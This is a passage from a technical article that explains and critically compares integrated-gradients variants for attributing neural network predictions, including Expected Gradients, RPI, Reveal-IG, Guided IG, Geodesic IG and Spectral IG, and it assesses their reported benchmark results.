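$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

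where $D$ is the data distribution and $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1. A program draws a training example as the reference point, picks one random position on the segment from there to the input, and computes the gradient at that position. It then multiplies by each feature's change and averages over many draws. Each draw takes one gradient evaluation, so 100 draws cost as much as a single run of IG with 100 steps.

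A single draw is a very rough estimate. With $(0.9, 0)$ as the reference point, a draw gives $(0, 3)$ if the position falls in the first 31% of the segment and $(0.1, 0)$ otherwise. Neither sums to 1, but their weighted average is $(0.07, 0.93)$. Completeness holds only for the full average, where the credits sum to

$$F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x')\big]$$

The credits sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the data. For a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, the average probability of "goldfish" is about 0.1%, so the credits account for nearly all of a confident prediction. For a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, the average is about one half, so the credits account only for the difference between the prediction and that average.

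Suppose the shop's records contain two equally common kinds of day, one with two left gloves and no right gloves, and the other with the reverse. Starting from $(2,0)$, the credits are $(-0.5, 1.5)$. The left gloves' credit is negative because their number falls from 2 to 1. Starting from $(0,2)$, the credits are $(1, 0)$. Expected Gradients averages these to $(0.25, 0.75)$.

With the same records, Expected Gradients gives credits of $(k/4,\ 3k/4)$ to the functions $h_k$, which all get identical credits from IG. The steep function $h_{50}$ gets $(12.5, 37.5)$. The function $h_0$, which ignores the right gloves, gets $(0, 0)$ because one left glove is the average stock. But if every day in the records had at least as many right gloves as left, no segment would enter the hidden region, and $x_2$ would get zero for every $k$. Expected Gradients therefore tends to reveal behavior that the data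 make relevant.

Expected Gradients also has an advantage when many inputs make up each glove count. Independent noise and independent random schedules then cancel out across the inputs, but real reference points can have all the left-hand inputs high together, and the two groups' total credits are then the same as with one input each. Similarly, a reference photograph may be bright where the dog stands and dark where the lawn lies. However, the inputs on the path between two photographs are double exposures, which are as unlike the training data as half-faded photographs.

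### How well Expected Gradients scores

Erion and colleagues designed Expected Gradients for use during training, where they penalize a model for attributions they consider undesirable, such as ones that change abruptly between neighboring pixels. Running IG at every training step would be very slow, but Expected Gradients needs only one draw per example because the errors average out over many steps.

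Erion and colleagues also compared Expected Gradients with IG on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. They report that Expected Gradients did significantly better, with $p = 7.2 \times 10^{-5}$, which corresponds to winning on 17 of the 18. The margins were small, such as 3.73 against 3.67 on a measure where the plain gradient scored 0.10. The significance test treats the measures as independent, although they are closely related ways of removing or keeping features.

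Later results are less favorable to Expected Gradients. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* compared it with IG on 1,000 ImageNet images, using 50 draws for Expected Gradients and 50 steps for IG. On a vision transformer, Expected Gradients scored below IG on all four measures. On a ResNet-50, it scored higher on two and lower on two. On three tabular datasets, small changes to the input altered Expected Gradients' attributions two to six times as much as IG's. Some of that difference may be sampling noise, since each Expected Gradients attribution used only 64 draws.

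*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) adds that the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This is likely because a random photograph differs from the input at almost every pixel, so almost every pixel's gradient is multiplied by a nonzero difference.

### Randomized Path-Integration

*Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) uses random reference points to explain how language models classify text. Its method, Randomized Path-Integration (RPI), differs from Expected Gradients in what it integrates over, how it draws reference points and what it does with the resulting maps.

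RPI does not start from the token embeddings. It uses attention scores, which a language model computes in each layer to set how much each token draws on the others. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own square table of scores. Let $a$ be all the tables in the last layer for the text being explained. RPI makes a reference point by adding noise to $a$:

$$b = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

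This is the diffusion process that image generators learn to reverse. The time $t$ is random, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as $t$ grows, so the reference points range from close to the real attention scores to almost pure noise.

For each reference point, RPI takes $n$ evenly spaced points $v_j$ on the straight segment from $b$ to $a$ and computes

$$m = \varphi\left(\frac{a-b}{n}\circ\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F_y}{\partial v_j}\circ v_j\right)$$

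where $F_y$ is the probability of the predicted class and $\circ$ multiplies tables entry by entry. The function $\varphi$ averages over the heads and keeps one row, which gives one number per token. In BERT and similar models, that row belongs to the special first token that the classifier reads. In Llama 2 and Mistral, it belongs to the last token, from which the model predicts its answer.

IG's formula does not have the final factor $v_j$. Barkan and colleagues include it to emphasize entries where both the gradient and the attention score are high, and it improved most of their evaluation scores slightly. The factor also breaks completeness. For a model that returns its single input unchanged, the input would get a credit of 1/2 instead of 1 on the path from 0 to 1.

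With 24 reference points and 30 steps each, RPI needs 720 gradient evaluations per text. Barkan and colleagues point out that these can run in parallel on a large enough GPU, and that people mostly use explanations for debugging and auditing, where quality matters more than speed.

The RPI experiments used BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Two of the four datasets, SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes, contain positive and negative film reviews. The other two contain short texts labelled by emotion and AG News articles labelled by topic. The five measures were comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 20% of tokens, the averages of both over cut-offs from 1% to 50%, and the change in the predicted class's log-probability after masking the top 20%.

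The main comparisons are with IG and with Sequential Integrated Gradients, which moves one word at a time from a mask token to its real value while keeping the other words fixed. The comprehensiveness scores for BERT, where higher is better, were:

| Dataset | IG | Sequential IG | RPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.334 | 0.378 | 0.549 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.278 | 0.353 | 0.622 |
| Emotions | 0.523 | 0.512 | 0.764 |
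| AG News | 0.264 | 0.265 | 0.231 |

For sufficiency, where lower is better, RPI scored slightly below zero on all four datasets, meaning the model was on average a little more confident when it saw only the top tokens. IG scored between 0.06 and 0.19.

RPI did not win every comparison, although Barkan and colleagues describe it as superior in every scenario. On AG News with BERT, both IG and Sequential Integrated Gradients beat it on three of the five measures. The paper reports no scores for plain IG on Llama 2 or Mistral. On these two models, RPI's lead in comprehensiveness over Sequential Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.069 against 0.065 for Llama 2 on SST2 to 0.803 against 0.584 for Llama 2 on the emotion dataset. On both film-review datasets, asking the instruction-following version of Llama 2 to rank the words gave better sufficiency than RPI.

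### Keeping the best of 24 maps

RPI does not average its 24 maps. It scores each one on the chosen measure and keeps the best:

$$m_{\mathrm{RPI}} = \arg\max_{m}\ \psi(m)$$

Here $\psi$ is the measure, such as comprehensiveness, that Barkan and colleagues then use to compare RPI with other methods. RPI gets 24 attempts, compared with one for IG. They varied the number of attempts for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, which shows how much the extra attempts matter.

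| Method | Maps to choose from | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1 | 0.183 | 0.278 |
| Sequential IG | 1 | 0.157 | 0.353 |
| RPI | 1 | 0.254 | 0.239 |
| RPI | 2 | 0.097 | 0.342 |
| RPI | 8 | −0.008 | 0.534 |
| RPI | 24 | −0.019 | 0.622 |
| IG with RPI's draws and selection | 24 | −0.017 | 0.614 |

With a single draw, RPI does worse than IG and Sequential Integrated Gradients on all five measures. When IG is given the same random draws and selection step, it nearly matches RPI, and it beats RPI on two of the measures missing from the table. So almost all of RPI's advantage over IG comes from drawing many maps and keeping the best one, not from the attention scores.

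Choosing the best of several maps raises the average score, whatever makes the maps differ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 24 is on average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean. RPI's comprehensiveness score grows with the number of maps in roughly this way. A standard deviation of 0.18 fits the increase from one map to two, and a normal distribution with that standard deviation predicts a score of 0.59 for 24 maps, close to the measured 0.62.

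Even random rankings, which use no gradients, would benefit from choosing the best of 24. In a ten-word sentence, the top 20% is two words, and there are 45 possible pairs. With 24 random rankings, there is a 42% chance that at least one puts the best-scoring pair at the top, and a 94% chance that at least one puts one of the five best pairs there. The chances are much lower in longer texts, but Barkan and colleagues did not include a best-of-24 random ranking as a control.

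The selected map also has no more coverage than one run of IG. It uses 30 gradients from one segment, and the other 23 segments only produced the lower-scoring maps it was chosen over. RPI's results therefore cannot show that wider coverage gives better explanations of a model. Averaging the 24 maps would have tested that more directly.

Barkan and colleagues say that their main results use the last layer, but their scores for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes match those they list for the layer two below it. This barely affects the comparison, because comprehensiveness was 0.610 for the last layer and 0.622 for the lower one.

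### The case for choosing by the measure

Barkan and colleagues argue that researchers do not agree on a single best measure, and that each one captures a different aspect of an explanation. Someone who cares about a particular aspect should then get the map that does best on it. The selection step needs only the model's outputs, not the correct labels, so a user could run it on any new text.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, take this argument further. They suggest that if a measure captures the quality of an explanation, we might as well search directly for the ranking that maximizes it. They built up rankings one word at a time, keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. For a RoBERTa model on film reviews, this search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.525 for IG and 0.682 for LIME, the best of the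 other methods. It also took slightly less time than LIME.

They then looked for signs that the search was exploiting the measure. The search's rankings also did well on a measure it had not used, the share of words that must be removed before the prediction flips. This share was 25% for the search and 40% for IG. Small random changes to the rankings did not make the scores collapse.

Zhou and Shah also trained models to rely on words that they planted in the text. The search found single planted words every time. When they instead replaced common words throughout the text, only 54% to 60% of the search's top-ranked words were the right ones. That was better than IG, at 48% to 49%, but worse than SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, at 62% to 65%. A high score on the measure therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation identifies what the model uses.

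Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how large the gap can be. They wrapped a model in a detector that recognizes texts with words missing. For complete texts, the wrapped model gives the original predictions, so the explanations stay the same. For incomplete texts, it returns whatever confidence improves the score. This raised IG's comprehensiveness from 0.03 to 0.73 on a dataset of yes/no questions, and raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65 on film reviews.

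This result shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the model's behavior on incomplete text, which can have little to do with its behavior on complete text. It does not show that RPI's scores are inflated in the same way, because ordinary models contain no such detector. Someone who accepts these measures anyway would do better to use direct search, because it needs no gradients or reference points.

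Because RPI selects a map separately for each measure, the five scores in a row of Barkan and colleagues' results can belong to five different explanations of the same prediction. They give examples where the map with the best sufficiency highlights different words from the map with the best comprehensiveness. A fairer test would choose the map with one measure and judge it with another.

### Learning which reference points win

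For image models, *BEE* (Baseline Exploration-Exploitation; Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) draws reference points of five types: noise centered on the real values, uniform noise, a blurred copy, a constant, and training examples. For each measure, it learns which type tends to produce the best map for a given image, and draws that type more often. By default it uses eight reference points, with ten steps each in the network's last layer, and again keeps the best map.

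On ResNet-101, this gave an insertion score of 51.2 and a deletion score of 11.2, compared with 39.9 and 13.5 for IG. Additional learning on each test image improved both scores slightly. Uniform noise most often gave the best deletion score (51% of the time), and noise around the real values most often gave the best insertion score (41%). Training examples gave the best scores only 2% and 11% of the time, respectively. This is only weak evidence against Expected Gradients, because each training-example map is an average over 100 examples. It probably varies less than a map from a single draw, so it is less likely to be the best of a set.

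Barkan and colleagues also plot the score of the best map so far as the number of draws grows. These curves cannot fall, so their rise means little, but they can be compared fairly at the same number of draws. The learned choice of types did better than choosing among the five at random. An appendix in the longer version, *BEE* (2024), reports that IG on the last layer without any search beat a searched version of pixel-level IG on most measures. So in image models, some of the improvement comes from the layer rather than the selection.

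### Reveal-IG: averaging the output before integrating

Expected Gradients follows many separate segments and averages the credits. Reveal-IG, which *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* introduced in June 2026, moves a whole cloud of inputs, or probe, which starts out wide and narrows around the real input. With $q_\theta$ for a probe whose settings are $\theta$, Reveal-IG divides among the features the change in the average output

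$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\theta}\big[F(z)\big]$$

For images, the probe adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value. Its center moves from the dataset's average color to the photograph, and its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.25, in units where pixel values have a standard deviation of about 1. The final noise is roughly 6% of the pixel range, near the low end of what people use for SmoothGrad. Each feature gets credit both for the shift in its center and for the narrowing of its noise:

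$$\text{credit}_i = \int_0^1 \big(G_{\mu_i}\,\dot\mu_i + G_{\sigma_i}\,\dot\sigma_i\big)\,dt$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the center and standard deviation for feature $i$, the subscripts on $G$ mark partial derivatives, and the dots mark rates of change along the path.

In the glove example, suppose the center moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$ while the standard deviation falls steadily from 1 to 0.25. The credits are about $(0.93, 0.64)$. They sum to 1.56 because the average output starts at −0.56, not 0. It starts below zero because the wide initial cloud includes negative numbers of gloves. The right gloves get credit because part of the early cloud lies where $x_1 > x_2$. In images, the center of the cloud still follows a straight segment, and the independent noise cancels over large areas, as it does in SmoothGrad.

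Reveal-IG came first or second on every image measure. The ResNet-50 scores include the insertion score minus the deletion score, with pixels ranked either by positive credit or by the absolute value of their credit. The last column is the correlation between the total credit of a random set of pixels and the change in output when those pixels are removed.

| Method | Ranked by positive credit | Ranked by size | Correlation with removal |
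|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.014 |
| Best other method | 0.104 | 0.199 | 0.036 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.080 |

The advantage is large only when the sign of the credit matters. Even then, the correlation is only 0.08, so the credits barely predict what happens when a random set of pixels is removed.

Much of the improvement also depends on where the path ends. With almost no noise in the final probe, the score for positive credit fell from 0.234 to 0.124, still above IG's 0.076. Explaining a slightly blurred version of the model therefore contributes more than the moving cloud does. The experiments do not include the natural comparison, SmoothGrad applied to IG. Results on tabular data were more mixed, and KernelSHAP, another Shapley-based method, often did better.

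The paper also measured where along the path each method accumulates attribution, averaged over 100 images. IG and Guided IG accumulate most of it early, while the image is still close to the reference point. Expected Gradients spreads it almost evenly, and Reveal-IG accumulates most of it late, when the image is close to the photograph.

Late accumulation fits the aim of explaining this particular image, but it is partly a result of how Reveal-IG is designed. Heavy noise hides most of what a classifier could recognize, so the average output probably changes little until the noise decreases. The curves show where each method assigns credit, but not whether that assignment is correct.

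A two-dimensional test shows more clearly why IG's early accumulation is a concern. In the test, a small bump in the model's output moves around a circle while the input stays fixed at $(1,1)$, always far from the bump. IG's attributions changed sharply whenever the bump crossed its straight-line path. Reveal-IG's attributions changed less because its wide early probes average the bump with the surrounding output.

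## Choosing one better path, or reweighting the same one

Random paths and random reference points spread the gradient evaluations over many routes. A competing explanation for what straight-line attribution misses is that the line passes through the wrong points. If so, one well-chosen path could replace the many that Jeon and colleagues average over.

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) give an example from an image classifier where the output hardly changes over the last 70% of IG's straight-line path, yet the gradient stays large. The contributions of individual pixels nearly cancel in the total there, but each pixel still accumulates its own. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the gradients tend to be correlated from one point to the next, so they don't average out along the path as randomly directed gradients would, and irrelevant pixels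 end up with credit.

### Guided IG: the smallest gradients first

Guided IG chooses its path as it goes:

1. Start at the reference point and compute the gradient.
2. Among the features that have not yet reached their final values, find the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those features toward their final values, and credit each with its slope times the distance it moved.
4. Compute the gradient at the new point and repeat until every feature has arrived.

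The aim is to keep the following total small:

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\right| d\alpha$$

Finding the best path would require knowing the model's output everywhere, so Guided IG makes the choice that looks best at each step.

In the original paper, the flattest features move first, and *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another path method, describes the rule the same way. Sarpong and Commey state it backwards, with the steepest features moving first. In the glove example, the actual rule raises the count that is already higher. The reversed rule would always raise the lower count, so the two would rise together along the line $x_1 = x_2$.

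A simplified version that moves one feature at a time shows the effect when it starts just to one side of the tie at $(0,0)$. At $(0, 0.01)$, $x_1$ is smaller and the gradient is $(1,0)$, so the rule raises $x_2$ to 3 first, and $x_1$ then gets all the credit. At $(0.01, 0)$, the gradient is $(0,1)$, so the rule raises $x_1$ first, and $x_2$ gets all the credit. The table also shows $h_{50}$, the function with the steep hidden region.

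| Function | Reference point | IG | Simplified Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min$ | $(0, 0.01)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| $\min$ | $(0.01, 0)$ | $(0.99, 0.01)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| $h_{50}$ | $(0, 0.01)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| $h_{50}$ | $(0.01, 0)$ | $(0.74, 0.75)$ | $(-48.5, 50)$ |

A difference of a hundredth of a glove thus reverses Guided IG's attribution for $\min$. The noise total can't be used to choose between the two attributions, because it equals 1 on every path where neither count falls.

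For $h_{50}$, the step-by-step rule also fails to find the low-noise path it is meant to find. At $(0.01, 0)$ the slopes are −49 and 50, so it raises $x_1$ first and accumulates a noise total of 98.5. Raising $x_2$ first would have kept the total to 1.5. The rule happens to expose the hidden region here, but a better search for a low-noise path would have avoided it. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding steep gradients away from the segment, because it is designed to avoid them.

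Kapishnikov and colleagues limit how far the path strays from the straight line by dividing the line at evenly spaced anchor points and running Guided IG on each piece. With 20 anchors, the credits for $\min$ starting from $(0.01, 0)$ become $(0.94, 0.06)$, close to IG's.

Guided IG is complete, like any path method. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it also preserves symmetry, although Sarpong and Commey write that it does not. In the proof, interchangeable features with equal values have equal gradients, so they move together along the path. This assumes that the gradient exists, but $\min$ has no gradient at a tie.

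Guided IG loses linearity because its path depends on the model. Suppose the shop's output is $\min(x_1, x_2) + 2x_1$. The extra term depends only on left gloves, so a linear method would not change the credit of $x_2$. But the term gives $x_1$ the larger gradient at $(0.01, 0)$, so Guided IG moves $x_2$ first, and the credit of $x_2$ drops from 1 to 0.01. The theorems that single out averages of monotone paths assume linearity, so they do not cover Guided IG.

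### How well Guided IG does

Kapishnikov and colleagues mainly measured how well each map matched the regions people had marked as relevant, with a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images | Retina photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
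| SmoothGrad applied to IG | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| SmoothGrad applied to Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.795 | 0.685 | 0.645 |

On ordinary photographs, Guided IG scores higher than IG, but averaging IG over noisy copies of the image improves the score more, though it takes more computation. On the retina photographs, a sample of only 165 images, this averaging lowers the score, and Guided IG without anchors scores below an edge detector that does not use the model.

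A second test needs no human labels. It uses a closed path, which goes from an image through two random points and back. The credits along this path must sum to zero, but individual credits need not be zero. Kapishnikov and colleagues define a feature's true credit as its average over all possible paths, which is zero for a closed path because each route cancels against its reverse. Guided IG's squared error was 19%, 24% and 28% of IG's on the three networks they tested. However, the test favors any method that assigns small credits, and a method that returned only zeros would score perfectly. The definition of true credit also fits poorly with Guided IG, which uses a single path, because the target is an average over many.

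Later comparisons of Guided IG with IG are mixed. Kim and colleagues, in their paper on Spectral Integrated Gradients, compared the two using DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score. Guided IG did better on ImageNet with all three networks but worse on pet photographs with two of them. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) found that Guided IG had a worse deletion score than IG on ImageNet with all six networks they tested. They argue that avoiding steep gradients discards useful signal along with the noise.

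Guided IG also takes longer than IG. Each step depends on the gradient from the one before, so a GPU cannot process the steps for one image in parallel. The path may also be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as IG's for $n$ features. Kim and colleagues, who propose a manifold-aligned variant, point out that Guided IG's intermediate images still stray from real data.

### Geodesic IG: the path of least resistance

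Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, replace the step-by-step rule with a search over whole paths. They measure distance by how much the model's output changes along the way:

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \big|\nabla F(\gamma(t))\cdot\dot\gamma(t)\big|\,dt$$

If the output rises from 0 to 3 and falls back to 1, the path has length 5. Geodesic Integrated Gradients integrates the gradient along a geodesic, which is a shortest path under this measure.

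Their motivating example is a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. Its output is nearly flat except at the boundary between the crescents. Points deep inside the upper crescent have nearly the same output, so Salek and Enguehard expect them to get similar credits. But for some of these points, most of the straight line from the reference point lies in the steep region. IG then gives one coordinate a large positive credit and the other a large negative one. The credits still add up to the right total, so checking completeness does not reveal the problem.

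One problem with this distance is that many paths tie for shortest. No path can be shorter than the difference in output between its ends, and every path along which the output never reverses direction has exactly that length. In the glove example, all paths on which neither count falls have length 1, including those that give the attributions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge such ties where the model is flat, but they also occur in the glove example, where the gradient is never zero.

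In practice, Geodesic IG uses different distances, which do pick out a path. For data with few features, it samples points, links each one to its nearest neighbors and finds the route with the lowest total weight. A link's weight is its ordinary length times the average size of the gradient along it, whatever direction the gradient points in. For $\min$ the gradient has size 1 on both sides of the tie, so the best route is the straight line and the credits are $(1,0)$. For $h_{50}$ the gradient has size 70 in the hidden region, so the route avoids that region and the credits are again $(1,0)$. Geodesic IG therefore gives both functions the same credits as $h_0$, which ignores $x_2$.

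Images have too many dimensions for that search. There, Salek and Enguehard start from the straight line and adjust its points $\gamma_j$ to reduce

$$E(\gamma) = \sum_j \Big(\big\|\gamma_j - \gamma_j^0\big\| + \beta\,\big\|\nabla F(\gamma_j)\big\|\Big)$$

where $\gamma_j^0$ is the original position on the line and $\beta$ sets how strongly to avoid steep regions. Their printed formula has a minus sign before $\beta$, which would attract the path to steep regions, but their description calls for a plus.

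A path of this kind can brighten a black pixel and darken it again, so Geodesic IG can assign attribution to black jets against a black reference image, where IG must give zero. But because the path is not monotone, the attributions can violate Sensitivity.

### An axiom that no path can always satisfy

Salek and Enguehard propose a stronger requirement than completeness, which they call No-Cancellation Completeness:

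$$\sum_i |A_i(x)| = |F(x) - F(x')|$$

Here $A_i(x)$ is the credit of feature $i$. Together with ordinary completeness, this requirement prevents one feature's positive credit from offsetting another's negative credit. The paper states a theorem that a path satisfies the requirement if and only if it is a geodesic.

The theorem is false. A counterexample is $F = x_1 - x_2$, with reference point $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$. The gradient is $(1,-1)$ everywhere, so every path gives credits of $(2,-1)$. Their absolute values sum to 3, but the output rises by only 1. Every path therefore fails the requirement, including the straight line, which is a geodesic here.

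The proof's error is the claim that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient. A path from $(0,0)$ that followed the gradient would head toward $(1,-1)$ and never reach $(2,1)$.

The requirement is also undesirable in itself, because an explanation should show that $x_2$ lowers the output by 1 in this example. Cancellation indicates noise only when the negative credit comes from a detour through a steep region, as in the crescents.

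The experiments do not depend on the theorem. On the crescents, Salek and Enguehard ranked the points by the sum of their absolute credits and counted how many of the top half the model assigned to the upper crescent. Over a range of noise levels in the data, Geodesic IG scored 0.531, IG 0.487 and Guided IG 0.361. Random ranking gives about 0.30, and the maximum is 0.60. This measure ignores how the credit divides between the two coordinates, so a method that always gave the whole change in output to the horizontal coordinate would score very well.

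The image test is more informative. On 100 photographs from Pascal VOC, with a ConvNeXt network, Geodesic IG had a comprehensiveness of 0.27. IG scored 0.21, Guided IG 0.20 and a random ranking 0.16. Geodesic IG's gain over IG is as large as IG's lead over the random ranking, though Salek and Enguehard report no margins of error. They also did not run ROAR or compare the method with SmoothGrad applied to IG, which would use far less computing. Geodesic IG took about 14 minutes per image, roughly 840 times as long as IG.

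### Large patterns before fine detail

Spectral IG, which Kim and colleagues introduced in May 2026, does not consult the model when it builds its path. For each color channel, it takes the difference between the photograph and the reference image and splits it into simple patterns by singular value decomposition. Each pattern $u_jv_j^\top$ is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, and its singular value $\sigma_j$ is its strength. The path adds the strong patterns first:

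$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_j \phi_j(\alpha)\,\sigma_j\,u_jv_j^\top$$

The schedule $\phi_j$ rises from 0 to 1 over a span of $\omega$, starting at $(1-\omega)(1-\sigma_j/\sigma_1)$. With the paper's setting of $\omega = 0.4$, the strongest pattern comes in over the first 40% of the path, and a pattern half as strong between 30% and 70%. With $\omega = 1$, all the patterns rise together and the path is IG's straight line.

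Strong patterns in a photograph tend to be large shapes, and weak ones texture and grain. Unlike stick-breaking paths, whose independent jumps cancel out over an area, the Spectral IG path can brighten the dog at a different rate from the lawn. It therefore reaches images that differ from IG's dimmed copies across large regions, but it is only one path. The two glove counts, arranged in a row, form a single pattern, so Spectral IG is the same as IG for the gloves.

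The path can also overshoot a pixel's final value. In a two-by-two image with three white pixels and one black one, the black pixel brightens to about 41% before returning to black, so it can receive attribution.

These are the DiffID scores on ImageNet, where higher is better. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. IG² (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) follows steep gradients, which is roughly the opposite of what Guided IG does.

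| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Paths that seek steep gradients and paths that avoid them both score better than the straight line here, so a better score evidently does not confirm the theory behind a path. The comparison is not clean, though, because IG² also uses a different reference point. Blur IG comes second on all three networks, which suggests that going from coarse to fine matters more than the particular decomposition.

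With ResNet18, Blur IG beat Spectral IG on both pets and flowers, but on CIFAR-10 Spectral IG had the best overall ROAR result of the methods tested. There, networks retrained with half of the pixels removed fell to about 30% accuracy. Spectral IG takes only about 16% longer than IG, so it is much easier to justify than Geodesic IG. Kim and colleagues caution that the decomposition is optimal for reconstructing the image, not for explaining the model. In a small trial on text, Spectral IG approached IG's performance only with a large $\omega$, when the two paths are nearly the same.

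*Diffusion Integrated Gradients* (Kim, Lee and Choi, 2026) generates paths with a diffusion model trained on paths from the stick-breaking process, and steers the sampling with user-supplied guidance. *Denoising Diffusion Path* also uses a diffusion model, but to address intermediate images that diverge from the training data. Kim, Lee and Choi report that their method matches or outperforms existing path methods, with DiffID scores of 0.637 on the pet photographs and 0.430 on 500 images from Mini-ImageNet. Such scores vary a lot with the network (Spectral IG's ranges from 0.521 to 0.653 on pets), so the size of the gain depends on IG's score in the same setup.

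### Changing the weights along the segment

Another group of methods keeps IG's segment and changes how much each point on it counts. These methods can lower noise, but they visit no new inputs. Most of them fit one formula:

$$A_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $g(\alpha)$ is the weight and IG has $g = 1$ throughout. For the gloves, the slope in $x_2$ is zero along the whole segment, so $x_2$ gets zero whatever the weights are. All the functions $h_k$ still get identical credits.

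Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, asked which part of the segment IG's credits come from. They split the segment at the point where the output has made 90% of its total change. For Inception-v3, this point is on average 28% of the way along, and the rest of the segment is saturated. They call the credits from before and after that point Left IG and Right IG.

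By completeness, the credits from the saturated part sum to only 10% of the total change. But their absolute values summed to about 2.5 times those from the first part, averaged over 2,500 ImageNet images. On ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the ratio was about 1.8. Positive and negative credits from the saturated part largely cancel in the sum but not in the heatmap. Much of what IG's maps show therefore comes from saturated stretches of the path, even though IG was meant to get around saturation.

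Their variant, Split IG, keeps only the first part. They tested it by removing pixels from highest attribution to lowest, and in the reverse order, and measuring the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking.

| Network | Left IG | Right IG | Full IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |

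Left IG was also the least sensitive to small changes in the image. The improvement over full IG is a modest 11% to 17%, but dropping the noisy part has almost no downside. These results use the logit, the raw class score before the model converts it to a probability. Miglani and colleagues note that explaining the probability instead can shrink the gradients where the model is nearly certain. They advise users to plot the output along the segment before trusting the map.

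*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* weights the segment in almost the opposite way. It draws random reference points on the segment, runs IG from each to the input and averages the results. A run covers the position $\alpha$ only if it starts before $\alpha$, which happens with probability $\alpha$ when the draws are uniform. The average over all runs therefore equals a single integral with weight $g(\alpha) = \alpha$, so the method needs no random sampling and takes the same amount of compute as IG.

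The credits now sum to the output at the input minus the average output along the segment. For the gloves they are $(1/2, 0)$.

The paper proves that if the gradient contains independent noise at every point, this weighting cuts the variance of each credit to a third. But it also shrinks the credits. For a linear function, each credit falls to half its IG value while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the credit. One of the paper's tests uses the linear function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, and the drop in variance it reports there does not account for the smaller credits.

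Path-Sampled IG's weighting helps only if gradients near the input carry more signal than those near the reference point, and Split IG's results suggest the reverse. For Inception-v3, where the average cut-off is 28% of the way along the path, Path-Sampled IG puts 92% of its weight on the saturated part, compared with 72% for IG. The Path-Sampled IG paper tests only three small formulas with artificial noise, so it doesn't establish whether the weighting helps on real networks.

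Entropy-Regularized IG, which Myana and colleagues propose, reweights the features instead of the positions. At each step along the segment, it takes the change in output and divides it among the features in proportion to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right)^{2}\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the credit spreads, and Myana and colleagues recommend $\tau = 3$. The shares always add up to 1, so the method is complete.

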